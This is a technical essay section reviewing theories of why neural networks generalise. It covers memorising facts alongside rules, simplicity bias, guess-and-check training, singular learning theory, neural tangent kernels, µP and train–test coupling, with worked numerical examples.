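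The calculation applies to models with fixed features when n and p are both large and the data behave like Gaussian data with the same covariance. In a network that learns its features, the λᵢ change during training.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Sometimes we want a model to memorise. To form English past tenses, it has to learn to add "-ed", but also to remember that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analyse a simple version of this problem in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026). The inputs are random Gaussian vectors. A fraction 1 − ε of the labels follow a linear rule, and the rest are random "facts". In training, the facts are identical to label noise, but the model is scored on recalling them as well as on applying the rule to new inputs.

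A linear classifier cannot both fit noisy labels and predict new ones well. Farné and colleagues therefore study kernel regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples and also describes some very wide networks. In high dimensions, two numbers summarise the kernel. μ₁² is the strength of its linear part, which the model uses to learn the underlying rule. μ⋆² is an extra similarity that each input has almost only with itself. This extra similarity lets the model recall individual training labels, and it has the same effect as a ridge penalty on predictions for new inputs.

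With squared loss, the model learns the rule best when the explicit penalty and μ⋆² add up to

μ₁² (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

When 10% of the examples are facts, the model can recall every fact and learn the rule as well as this method allows, without an explicit penalty, if μ⋆² is about 0.94μ₁². If μ⋆² is smaller, learning the rule that well requires an explicit penalty, which makes the model forget some facts. If it is larger, the model recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. With the same share of facts and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the method's lowest error on the rule is 20.8%. A learner that is given the way the data were generated, but not the rule itself, can reach 20.1%.

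Once the dataset is large enough, a hundredfold increase in examples reduces the kernel method's error on the rule about tenfold, while the best possible error falls a hundredfold. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match the faster rate and still recall the facts.

They also trained convolutional networks on 6,144 CIFAR-10 images, giving the cats and dogs their true labels and the 1,228 cars random ones. They then froze every layer except the output layer, which they refitted with different ridge penalties. With random, untrained features, the model with the best test accuracy on cats and dogs failed to reproduce many of the car labels. With features learned by a four-layer network, the model with the best test accuracy still reproduced every car label. This is encouraging, but the task is easier than the one in the theory. Cars look unlike cats and dogs, so the network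 could use separate features for them. Randomly labelling some of the cats and dogs would be a harder test.

### How much of this applies to language models?

Little of the theory of exact fitting applies directly to the main training run of a language model, which uses most of its text about once. The model has not yet trained on the text in a fresh batch, so its loss on that batch before the update is an estimate of the test loss, and there is almost no generalisation gap to explain. The model also never comes close to fitting the text exactly, because many continuations of a sentence are plausible and an exact fit would require predicting each actual next token with certainty.

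This is consistent with *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), which notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, and suggests early stopping and stochastic gradient descent as possible reasons. Belkin and colleagues argued earlier that the classical U-shaped curve may suit very large datasets better. Their estimate that fitting ImageNet exactly might take a billion parameters seems too high for fitting the labels alone, since Inception v3 fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels with about 24 million. Their argument is stronger for language models, whose training loss stays well above zero.

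Repeating even a small part of the training text can make a language model worse. In 2022, Danny Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on mostly unique text but repeated a small part of it many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform like a model half its size. In some runs, test loss rose partway through training and then fell again, as in double descent. Fine-tuning can also involve several passes over a small dataset, so a model may fit errors in that data.

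The renormalisation account does not require interpolation, because it describes the effect of limited data on both sides of the interpolation threshold, but it still assumes fixed features. The rules-and-facts model addresses a real problem for language models, but its kernel recalls facts by fitting individual examples exactly. One update on one sentence rarely produces an exact fit, so the model is more relevant to facts that recur in the training text.

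## Do networks favour simple functions?

A network can favour some functions over others even without training, because some functions are computed by many more settings of its weights. If we drew weights at random until they fit the training data, we would probably get one of these functions. According to the volume hypothesis, it would usually generalise, because functions that generalise fill most of the low-loss volume. This volume is the share of weight space (under a stated distribution, such as uniform between −1 and 1) where the training loss is below a given level. Gradient descent would then matter mainly because it is faster than drawing weights at random.

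Volume alone could be enough to explain generalisation, as a short calculation shows. Suppose random weights compute the true function with probability p. Any function with a true error above ε fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−εn). On average, then, at most e^(−εn) of all random draws of the weights give a function that fits the data but has an error above ε, while a fraction p give the true function. Among the draws that fit, the share with an error above ε is therefore at most e^(−εn)/p. If p is one in a million and there are 1,000 examples, fewer than 1% of the fitting draws have an error above 1.9%, however many weights the network has. The compression bounds use the same argument, with description length in place of ln(1/p). This bound is useful only if p is large enough for the functions we want to learn.

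### Networks with random weights

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured these probabilities for a small network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions with a yes-or-no output. They sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies fitted a curve on which the most common function accounts for about 1% of samples. If all functions were equally likely, we would not expect to see any of them twice.

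The common functions were also simple, in the sense that a Lempel–Ziv compressor (the kind of method used in zip files) could greatly shorten their lists of 128 outputs. A function whose list compressed to size K had a probability below roughly 2^(−aK+b), for constants a and b. Theorists call this preference simplicity bias.

Experiments with the ReLU network could not show whether simplicity bias causes generalisation, because the bias hardly changes with the distribution of the weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, therefore used tanh activations, with which the bias weakens as the random weights get larger. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. On simple targets, networks with large initial weights (a standard deviation parameter of 8) made many more errors than networks with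 small ones (a parameter of 1). On very complex targets, both kinds of network did badly.

Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K, so the bias has to offset this exponential growth to keep complex functions from dominating in total. If each function has probability proportional to 2^(−aK), the functions of complexity K have total probability proportional to 2^((1−a)K). This total is the same at every level of complexity when a = 1, but when a = 0.9 it is 256 times as large for functions of complexity 100 as for functions of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues found that the total was nearly flat for networks with small weights and heavily tilted towards complex functions for those with large weights.

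Large initial weights also change how gradient descent behaves, so comparing test errors does not isolate the effect of volume. Mingard and colleagues addressed this with a prediction based on an approximate form of Bayes' rule, which involves no gradients. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity under random weights by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training data. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that a variant of SGD found, for both sizes of weights. The evidence for larger systems is only qualitative. In the 2023 preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also did worse as the initial weights grew, but these problems were too large for the Bayesian prediction.

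### Which components set the preference?

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue that networks have no general preference for simplicity. They gave random weights to many architectures, evaluated each network on a grid of inputs and measured how complicated the pattern of outputs was.

| Towards simpler functions | Little effect | Towards more complex functions |
|---|---|---|
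| ReLU and similar activations | Width | Tanh, Gaussian and sine activations |
| Small weights | Size of the bias terms | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying internal signals together |

Layer normalisation rescales the signals in each layer to a standard size, and residual connections add a layer's input to its output. The components interact. With ReLU, for example, neither depth nor large weights had much effect on the bias towards simple functions. Transformers with random weights produced simple sequences, and changing the architecture altered this bias too.

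The team also built a network with no preference among frequencies by making its weights the strengths of fixed waves. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice. Too strong a preference for simplicity can also hurt performance. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an algorithm to learn the activation function for each task. For image classification, the best activations were nearly identical to ReLU and a smooth variant of it. On several other tasks, activations that favour more complex functions did better. So the success of ReLU networks partly reflects which tasks people have tried and which architectures researchers kept because they worked.

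### What does "simple" mean?

We need a measure of simplicity that does not refer to the network, because if "simple" meant "having a large volume", simplicity bias would be true by definition. The candidate measures disagree. Two functions of seven bits illustrate this: parity, and majority, which is 1 if at least four bits are 1.

**Description length** is the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Both functions have short programs. No algorithm can calculate this length in general, and changing the programming language can change it by up to a constant, which may be larger than a table of 128 bits. Compressors give a usable substitute but miss many patterns. For instance, a Lempel–Ziv compressor would treat the binary digits of π as random.

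**Circuit size** is the number of logic gates needed to compute the function. With two-input gates, majority needs more than parity, which needs six, the fewest possible for a function that depends on all seven bits.

**Frequency** measures how quickly the output changes with the input. Flipping one bit always changes the parity, so parity has the highest possible frequency. Flipping one bit changes the majority of seven bits only when the other six are evenly split, which happens 31% of the time.

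**Weight norm** is the size of the smallest weights that compute the function. If a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units receives only the sum of the bits, the absolute changes in its output's slope must total at least 12 to compute parity exactly, compared with 2 for majority. When each unit's input weight is 1 or −1, these totals are also the smallest possible sums of absolute output weights.

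Parity is therefore the simpler function by circuit size, but the more complex one by frequency and weight norm. A function can also be simple by frequency but complex by description length. A curve made of ten slow waves has only low frequencies, but if the height of each wave is a random 20-digit number, the curve takes hundreds of bits to describe.

In practice, the measures often agree. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues found close correlations between frequency, polynomial order and compressibility in random networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that functions were also less probable when their smallest Boolean expression was larger or their output was more sensitive to the input. They left open which measure best captures the regularity of real data. We can't learn much about functions like parity from these correlations, because random ReLU networks overwhelmingly produce low-frequency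 functions.

### Guess and check

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested the volume hypothesis directly by training networks with "guess and check". They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network classified every training example correctly. They used LeNet, a small image classifier with over 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. This method is only practical for tiny training sets. If a random network had an independent 50% chance of getting each label right, fitting 32 labels would take about four billion draws.

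The accepted networks generalised about as well as networks trained by SGD. This was not inevitable, since the same architecture can fit all the training images and misclassify all 10,000 test images, as the team notes in slides on the paper, *Loss landscape is all you need*. The slides also specify that the comparison is between networks with similar training loss, after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. Without that condition, SGD would do much better, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

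Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with the comparison. Starting SGD from weights between −1 and 1 produces large output scores. As soon as the network gets every example right, the loss is tiny and training almost stops, leaving a narrow margin. With a standard initialisation, SGD did far better. For 2,000 networks trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, the average test accuracies were:

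| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from a standard initialisation | 96.3% |

Guessing at random between two digits gives about 50%, so the architecture alone accounts for roughly 70% of the improvement over chance, and gradient descent accounts for the rest. Gradient descent's share grew when the networks were widened, because SGD improved while guess and check hardly changed. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the decline to the architecture, though only for training sets this small.

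Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check improves with width. Peleg and Hein reproduced that result using the original method of rescaling the loss, but found the opposite when they rescaled it by an estimate of how fast the output can change with the input. Average test accuracy does not depend on how the loss is rescaled, so it is the safer comparison.

Theoretical results on larger networks are mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies guess and check for matrix factorisation and proves that generalisation gets worse with width and better with depth. We can see why in the linear case. Each entry of a product of two random matrices is a sum with as many terms as the network is wide. As the width grows, the suitably scaled entries become independent random numbers, so fitting the known entries does not help predict the missing ones. Depth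 helps because a product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others. The product is therefore close to rank 1, which helps when the target has low rank.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a more favourable result for ReLU networks with continuous weights. They consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data. If a smaller network, of width w and depth d, could also explain the data, the error is at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms. They prove this by counting the ways to embed the small network in the large one. Only the weights that feed the small network's units need to be close to particular values, and the others are free. In a network of width 1,000 and depth 10, which has about nine million weights, embedding a small network of width 10 restricts only about 100,000 of them,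 so the bound is far tighter than one based on all nine million.

This is still a worst-case guarantee, and in the same example it is informative only with well over 100,000 training examples. It also weakens as W grows, so it does not explain why widening a network would improve its predictions. Madhow and Wang also consider the case where a fraction q of the labels are wrong. If the depth grows suitably with the data, the error is then of order Wq. At width 1,000, that is useful only if far fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

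### Singular learning theory

A network can usually compute the same function in many ways. Swapping two hidden units, together with their weights, leaves the function unchanged, and 40 units have about 8 × 10^47 possible orders. Rescaling the weights on either side of a ReLU unit, as in Dinh and colleagues' example, also preserves the function. If the weight out of a unit is zero, the weights into it can take any value. Classical statistics instead assumes a single best setting of the parameters, with the loss rising around it like a bowl. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing in the 1990s, drops this assumption.

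The theory describes how fast the low-loss volume shrinks as we tighten the tolerance e. Let V(e) be the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is less than e above its lowest value. For small e, V(e) is proportional to e^c, possibly multiplied by a power of ln(1/e), where c is called the learning coefficient. A smaller c means more volume at a tight tolerance.

| Excess loss | V(e) | c | V(0.0001) |
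|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2e^(1/2) | 1/2 | 0.02 |
| w⁴ | 2e^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0.2 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πe | 1 | 0.0003 |
| (w₁w₂)², weights between −1 and 1 | 4e^(1/2)(1 + ½ ln(1/e)) | 1/2 | 0.22 |

An ordinary bowl in P parameters has c = P/2. The last row also has two parameters, but its loss is zero whenever either of them is zero, so its minimum is a cross. At this tolerance, the cross has about 700 times the volume of the two-parameter bowl. However, c does not measure flatness. The loss 100w² is a hundred times as sharp as w² but has the same c, because the factor of 100 only multiplies the volume by a constant. This is why *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, says that generalisation is "not just a question of broad basins".

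A single hidden unit shows how c relates to simplicity. Suppose a unit without an activation function multiplies a weighted sum of 100 inputs by an output weight, for 101 weights in all. If the true function is zero, setting the output weight to zero is enough, whatever the other weights are, and c is 1/2. If the true function is a particular nonzero weighted sum, 100 numbers must be right, and c is 50. Functions that leave parts of the network unused have a smaller c.

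Volume then competes with accuracy. A Bayesian learner gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is the average loss per example. Around a minimum, most of this probability lies where the excess loss is around 1/n or less. That region has a volume of about n^(−c), so the total probability is about n^(−c)e^(−nL). Taking minus the logarithm gives what Watanabe calls the free energy:

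free energy ≈ n·L + c·ln n

The learner assigns the most probability to the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower per example than solution A, but its coefficient is 5 higher. B has the lower free energy only if 0.01n is greater than 5 ln n, which requires about 4,200 examples. With 1,000 examples, B's better fit lowers its free energy by 10 relative to A's, but its smaller volume raises it by 34.5, so A is about 45 billion times as likely. With 10,000 examples, the two effects are 100 and 46, and almost all the probability moves to B.

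For an ordinary bowl, the second term is (P/2) ln n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion. Watanabe also proved that a Bayesian learner's expected test loss exceeds the best achievable by about c/n. In both formulas, c replaces half the number of parameters, so a huge network with a small c can generalise like a small model.

These formulas hold in the limit of many examples, and real datasets may be far from that limit. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.000001w² has c = 1/2, but its volume behaves as if c were 1/4 until the tolerance falls to about 10^(−12). It would take around a trillion examples for the difference to show.

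### Measuring the coefficient

Nobody can calculate c exactly for a large network, but it can be estimated. If V(e) is proportional to e^c and we sample weights with probability proportional to e^(−t × excess loss), the average excess loss is c/t, so multiplying the measured average by t gives c. Edmund Lau and colleagues turned this into a practical method in 2023. They start from the trained weights and run gradient descent with random noise added at each step, plus a pull towards the starting point that keeps the weights nearby. They set t to n/ln n. With a million examples, t is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.002 gives an estimate of about 145. The result is called the local learning coefficient.

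Lau and colleagues checked the method on networks with up to 100 million weights and no activation functions, for which exact values are known. For other networks there is no such check, and the estimate can depend on the size of the steps and the strength of the pull. Training rarely ends exactly at a minimum, so the noise can lower the loss and make the estimate negative.

In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient while training a small transformer language model with two attention layers. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimated coefficient levelled off. These stages matched changes in the model's behaviour. The model first learned to predict common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and then to continue patterns from earlier in the text. George Wang and colleagues later estimated coefficients for individual attention heads and used them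 to follow how the heads took on different roles.

The coefficient can also be interpreted as a description length. A region with volume e^c takes about c·log₂(1/e) bits to specify, so each halving of the tolerance adds c bits. In 2025, Einar Urdshals and colleagues tested this connection on Pythia, a family of open language models. They compressed the models by rounding their weights and by other methods, and found that the estimated coefficient correlated closely, and in some cases linearly, with how far a model could be compressed. This supports using the coefficient as a measure of complexity, but it does not show that lower complexity caused better predictions.

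### Is gradient descent a Bayesian sampler?

The free energy formula describes a learner that samples weights in proportion to their probability. Gradient descent instead follows a path from its starting point, so it can miss a large region or end up in a small one.

Gradient descent has great difficulty learning the parity of 50 hidden bits out of 100, although a network with about 240 weights can compute it. If each weight needs ten bits of precision, random weights compute this parity with a probability of about 2^(−2400). By the calculation at the start of this section, at least 99% of the random draws that fit 50,000 examples would then have an error below 3.4%. A Bayesian sampler would therefore learn the rule, given enough computing time.

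However, when Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks already accepted by guess and check, test accuracy improved in almost every run. SGD must therefore be moving towards functions that generalise better than those occupying most of the parameter volume with zero training error.

Defenders of the volume hypothesis can reply that zero training error is too weak a condition, which explains part of the difference. Guess and check accepts a network that barely gets each example right, whereas the Bayesian formula favours lower loss. But when Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after one pass through the data, with normalised losses similar to those of guess and check, SGD still had better test accuracy at the same loss.

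Another reply is that SGD may resemble a Bayesian sampler well enough in practice. In 2021, Mingard and colleagues compared how often SGD and Bayesian sampling reached particular functions, and found broad agreement across several datasets and architectures. Peleg and Hein object that the comparison relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The Boolean experiments avoid that approximation, but they involve only 128 inputs. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why overparameterised networks generalise at all, not why one well-trained network does better than another.

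Singular learning theory may also be useful when training is not Bayesian. In 2025, Liam Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of examples from linear regression problems. When the training problems were moderately varied, the transformers first learned a general method and later specialised in the particular problems they had seen. The general method had a higher loss but a lower local learning coefficient, so the free energy formula predicts this order if we treat further training as more data. That is an analogy, because Watanabe's theorem is about the number of examples, not training steps. We can measure the coefficient wherever training ends, but we need a theory of the training path to explain why it ended there.

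## What do infinitely wide networks explain?

Theorists can calculate the whole path of training for some very wide networks because these networks behave almost like linear models, for which gradient descent is a solved problem. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that this resemblance grows as the hidden layers widen, provided the starting weights are scaled in a standard way.

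### The neural tangent kernel

Near its starting weights θ₀, a network is close to its tangent:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This is linear in the weights but not in the input x, so it can still represent complicated functions. A gradient step that corrects the output at a training input x′ moves the weights along ∇f(x′; θ₀). That changes the output at any other input x in proportion to

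K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how far a correction at one input carries over to another.

Take the squared loss, (1/2n) times the sum of squared errors, and gradient flow. The list r of errors on the n training examples then obeys

dr/dt = −(1/n) K r

where K is now the table of kernel values for every pair of training inputs. Along an eigenvector of K/n with eigenvalue λ, the error shrinks as e^(−λt), independently of the other eigenvectors.

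Suppose two training inputs are similar, and the kernel is 1.01 between each input and itself and 0.99 between the two. The eigenvalues of K/n are 1 for the error that the two inputs share and 0.01 for the difference between their errors. At time 5, 0.7% of the shared error remains, compared with 95% of the difference. The network takes about a hundred times as long to learn to tell the two inputs apart as it does to learn what they have in common.

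### Low frequencies first

The same reasoning explains why wide networks learn functions that vary slowly before those that vary quickly. A low-frequency wave has similar values at nearby inputs, so corrections at those inputs reinforce one another. For a high-frequency wave, the corrections mostly cancel. Theorists call this order of learning spectral bias.

In 2019, Ronen Basri and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for wide two-layer ReLU networks with bias terms and inputs spread evenly around a circle. The eigenvalue for a wave of frequency k falls roughly as 1/k², so a wave with ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long to learn. The predicted learning times matched experiments on shallow and deep networks.

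We can also use the kernel to distinguish true labels from random ones. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora, Simon Du and colleagues proved that the test loss of a wide two-layer network is at most about √(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n), where y is the list of training labels. For the two similar inputs above, yᵀK⁻¹y is 1 if both labels are 1, and 100 if one is 1 and the other −1. Similar inputs often get opposite labels when the labels are random, so the bound can be small for true labels and vacuous for random ones.

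### Predicting test error

If we know the kernel and the target function, we can predict the test error itself rather than only bound it. The network's features are its gradients at the starting weights, which are fixed, so the renormalisation formula of Atanasov and colleagues applies. The λᵢ are now the eigenvalues of the kernel over the whole distribution of inputs, and each has an eigenfunction, a pattern across all possible inputs.

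Suppose the kernel has ten eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 and a thousand with eigenvalue 0.01, and there are 100 examples without label noise. With no explicit penalty, the formula gives an effective penalty κ of 0.1. The predicted test error is then 1% of the target's variance if the target is made of the ten strong eigenfunctions, and 99% if it is made of the thousand weak ones, which is hardly better than always guessing the mean. The network, training procedure and amount of data are the same in both cases, so generalisation depends on how much of the target lies in the strong eigenfunctions. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) calls this property task-model alignment, following earlier work on kernels.

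Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan tested such predictions in 2020 and 2021. The formula closely matched the test error of kernel regression on real images, including MNIST digits, as the training set grew. The formula gives a quantitative prediction that the bounds do not, but its accuracy for an ordinary network depends on how closely the network follows its kernel.

Finite networks often do not follow their infinite-width limit closely enough for it to explain their performance fully. In a second paper from 2019, Arora, Du and colleagues calculated the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network and used it to classify CIFAR-10 images. Its test accuracy was about 77%, roughly six percentage points below that of a finite network of the same design trained without batch normalisation and similar aids. The kernel therefore accounts for much of the network's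 performance on this task but misses an important part.

### Why the features stand still

What the kernel misses is feature learning. To see why, consider a network with m hidden units whose output is a scaled sum:

f(x) = s · Σⱼ aⱼ hⱼ(x)

Suppose that at some input each hⱼ is 1 or −1, each aⱼ starts with a size of about 1, and training has to raise the output by 1. Gradient descent on the aⱼ changes each aⱼ by the same amount in the direction that raises the output, so each change has to be 1/(sm).

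| Scale s, for m = 10,000 | Change needed in each aⱼ |
|---|---|
| 1/√m = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1/m = 0.0001 | 1 |

The NTK limit uses the first scale. As m grows, each weight moves less, but the combined changes still fit the data. The weights inside the hidden units also move less, so in the limit each unit responds to the same inputs after training as before. Huang and Deng call this the lazy regime. Width is not the only cause. Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach showed in 2018 that many differentiable models become lazy if we multiply the output by a large enough constant and subtract its starting value.

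This rules out the NTK limit as a general account of deep learning. Engineers routinely pre-train a network on one task and reuse its hidden layers for another. In the limit, those layers would be as random after pre-training as before, so reusing them would bring no benefit. Greg Yang and Edward Hu demonstrated this in 2021 with Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word. In the limit, the lists stay essentially random, and words with related meanings do not move closer together.

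The kernel may be more useful after pre-training. If the features are already suitable, fine-tuning may need only small changes to the weights, and the tangent at the pre-trained weights could describe their effect well. In 2023, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the model RoBERTa on small training sets for 14 language tasks. When they posed a task as filling in a missing word, as in pre-training, fine-tuning often behaved like kernel regression. Even in these cases, the kernel's useful features come from pre-training, which the theory does not explain.

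### The mean-field limit

With the second scale, 1/m, the weights have to move by about their own size, however wide the network is. The learning rate must grow with m to make this happen in a reasonable time, because each weight's gradient is smaller. In 2018 several groups worked out the resulting limit for networks with one hidden layer. Instead of following each unit, they describe the network by a probability distribution ρ over the weights a unit can have:

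f(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x) ρ(da, dw)

Training moves this distribution. Physicists call such a description a mean-field theory because each unit responds only to the average effect of all the others. The units can now specialise in directions that matter for the task. Huang and Deng note that this specialisation happens in a sharp transition in some models but not in others.

However, the equation for ρ is nonlinear and rarely has an explicit solution. Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that, under conditions that include a sufficiently spread-out initialisation, gradient flow reaches the lowest possible training loss if it converges. Their result does not establish whether the network generalises.

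### Learning rates that transfer

Yang and Hu extended the feature-learning limit to deep networks in 2021. They classified how the initial weights, the learning rates and the scale of each layer can depend on width. Every choice in their family that trains stably and changes the output leads to either feature learning or a fixed kernel, never both. The maximal update parameterisation, or µP, is the choice that lets every layer change as much as possible without becoming unstable.

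In a network of width m, a hidden unit adds up m inputs. Random starting weights of size 1/√m give a sum of about 1, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The effects of the weight updates add up instead, because the gradient gives each update the sign that pushes the sum in the same direction as the others. With Adam, each weight moves by about the learning rate η in one step, so the sum changes by about mη. At a rate of 0.001, the change is about 1 for a width of 1,000, but about 10 for a width of 10,000, which would disrupt training. µP therefore divides the learning rate for hidden layers by the width, and starts the output weights at a size of about 1/m instead of 1/√m.

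With these rules, the best base learning rate stays nearly the same as the network widens, so an engineer can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the large model's training run. The original rules cover changes in width, and other changes, such as in depth or batch size, need separate rules.

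Simon and colleagues cite the transfer of settings from small to large models as a practical success of theory. The transfer is also evidence that feature-learning limits describe real training better than the NTK limit does. µP keeps training comparable across widths, but it does not explain why the trained networks generalise.

### A kernel that moves

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, try to keep the kernel calculation while allowing features to change. At each moment of gradient flow, the training outputs still move according to the kernel at the current weights. Litman and Guo add up its effect over a whole run in a matrix W, defined so that

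loss removed by training = gᵀ W g

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the training outputs at the start. They call the directions in which W is zero the reservoir. The remaining directions, at right angles to the reservoir, form the signal channel.

Errors in the reservoir cannot affect predictions on new inputs. For a direction h, the quantity hᵀWh is the squared speed at which an error along h would move the weights, summed over the training run. If this total is zero, an error along h never moves the weights, and training can change test predictions only by moving the weights. This holds however much the kernel changes.

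Litman and Guo attribute benign overfitting to label noise that sits in the reservoir when the network fits its training data exactly. This cannot be right for squared loss, because their proof implies that error in the reservoir stays constant throughout training. If the network ends with no training error, there was none in the reservoir to begin with.

The explanation still fails if the reservoir is defined more loosely. *eNTK eigenvalue spectrum*, a reading note on an essay version of the theory, points out that in real networks the reservoir consists of directions in which W is small, not exactly zero. For a fixed kernel, the value of W in a direction with eigenvalue λ is (n/2)(1 − e^(−2λT)) after time T. With λ = 0.01, W is at 10% of its maximum at time 5 but almost 100% at time 500, so a direction leaves the reservoir as the network fits it. The reservoir can explain why stopping early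 keeps noise out of the predictions, but not why fitting noise is sometimes harmless. Litman and Guo's formula for a fixed kernel gives the same reason for this as the theory of linear regression, which is that fitted noise may barely affect new predictions.

They offer a second defence against noise in the signal channel. In stochastic gradient descent, random fluctuations between batches partly cancel, so their effect grows with the square root of training time, while a consistent signal grows in proportion to time. But noise in a fixed training set also has a consistent part, because the same wrong labels are reused throughout training. The theorem shows that this part is small by assuming that the gradient on a training example would be almost the same if the network had not been trained on that example. This assumption fails if the network has memorised the example.

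### Does the theory predict test results?

Litman and Guo's main theorem is that, under gradient flow with a quadratic loss, the change in the test outputs over any period of training equals a matrix A times the change in the training outputs. They call this train–test coupling. In their experiment, the change in the kernel peaked at 4.8 times the kernel's original size and settled at 2.4 times, so training was far from lazy. The calculated changes in the test outputs had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual ones and a relative error of 0.165.

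A can be computed only after the run, so those figures are not a forecast. The formula for A uses the gradients of the network's outputs at the test inputs throughout training. Given those gradients and the weight changes, the chain rule already gives how the test outputs change.

It is also unsurprising that some matrix links the two changes. If two training outputs change by 1 and 2 and a test output changes by 3, the row (0.6, 1.2) links them, since 0.6 × 1 + 1.2 × 2 = 3. The theorem is somewhat stronger, because the same A has to work for every initial error that the same sequence of kernels could act on. Still, the correlation of 0.991 shows only that the calculation reproduces a completed run, not that anyone could have predicted the test outputs beforehand.

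Litman and Guo also prove that the training run alone cannot determine how test outputs change. Any smooth network can be given an extra term that is zero at every training input, whatever the weights, but depends on the weights at one test input. Training proceeds exactly as before, yet the output at that test input changes by a different amount. To exclude such cases, they assume that the output varies smoothly with the input, and obtain a bound that shrinks as n^(−(m/d − 1/2)) for data with d underlying dimensions and outputs with m well-behaved derivatives. With 20 dimensions, the output needs 30 such derivatives for the bound to shrink like 1/n. Litman and Guo acknowledge that this result is most informative for low-dimensional data.

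Amir, who extends the theory, also concludes that a training signal can visibly affect test outputs without improving them. For example, if an output should rise from 0 to 1, a move of 0.5 in the right direction cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.25, while an equally visible move in the wrong direction raises it to 2.25. Amir gives conditions under which a single training run generalises to one distribution of inputs and fails on another, and shows that we cannot in general tell from the training dynamics alone whether or when a network will generalise.

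One part of Litman and Guo's work does look ahead. They derive a rule that updates a weight only if

μ² > σ²/(b − 1)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that weight's gradient across a batch of b examples. This holds when the gradients of different examples agree, on average, about which way to move the weight. With 33 examples and a mean gradient of 0.1, the rule allows an update if the variance is 0.16 but not if it is 0.64.

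The rule needs no test data, and the reported results are promising. On division modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise long before they generalise, a small transformer trained with the rule reached 95% accuracy on unseen examples after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 steps with AdamW, a common version of Adam. When Litman and Guo fine-tuned a language model with 500 million weights on human preferences, 30% of which had been deliberately reversed, final accuracy was 64.1% with the rule and 56.6% without it. These are small experiments on tasks where noise or memorisation is a known problem. We would also learn little about the reservoir from the rule's success, because the rule follows from a simpler argument that treats each example in a batch as a test case for the others.

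### Are real networks close to infinite ones?

A fixed kernel allows predictions before training, but only for networks whose features barely change. Feature-learning limits might remove that restriction if finite networks are close enough to them. Some theorists conjecture that a finite network approximates an infinite one as a grid of points approximates a smooth surface (the discretisation hypothesis). If they are right, a theory could describe the infinite network first and treat finite size as a correction.

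Simon and colleagues compare such limits to the thermodynamic limit in physics, which treats a gas as if it had infinitely many molecules. A litre of air has more than 10²² molecules, so its average properties fluctuate by around one part in 10¹¹. By the same square-root rule, an average over 10,000 hidden units fluctuates by about 1%. Whether 1% matters depends on how much later layers and training steps amplify or dampen it.

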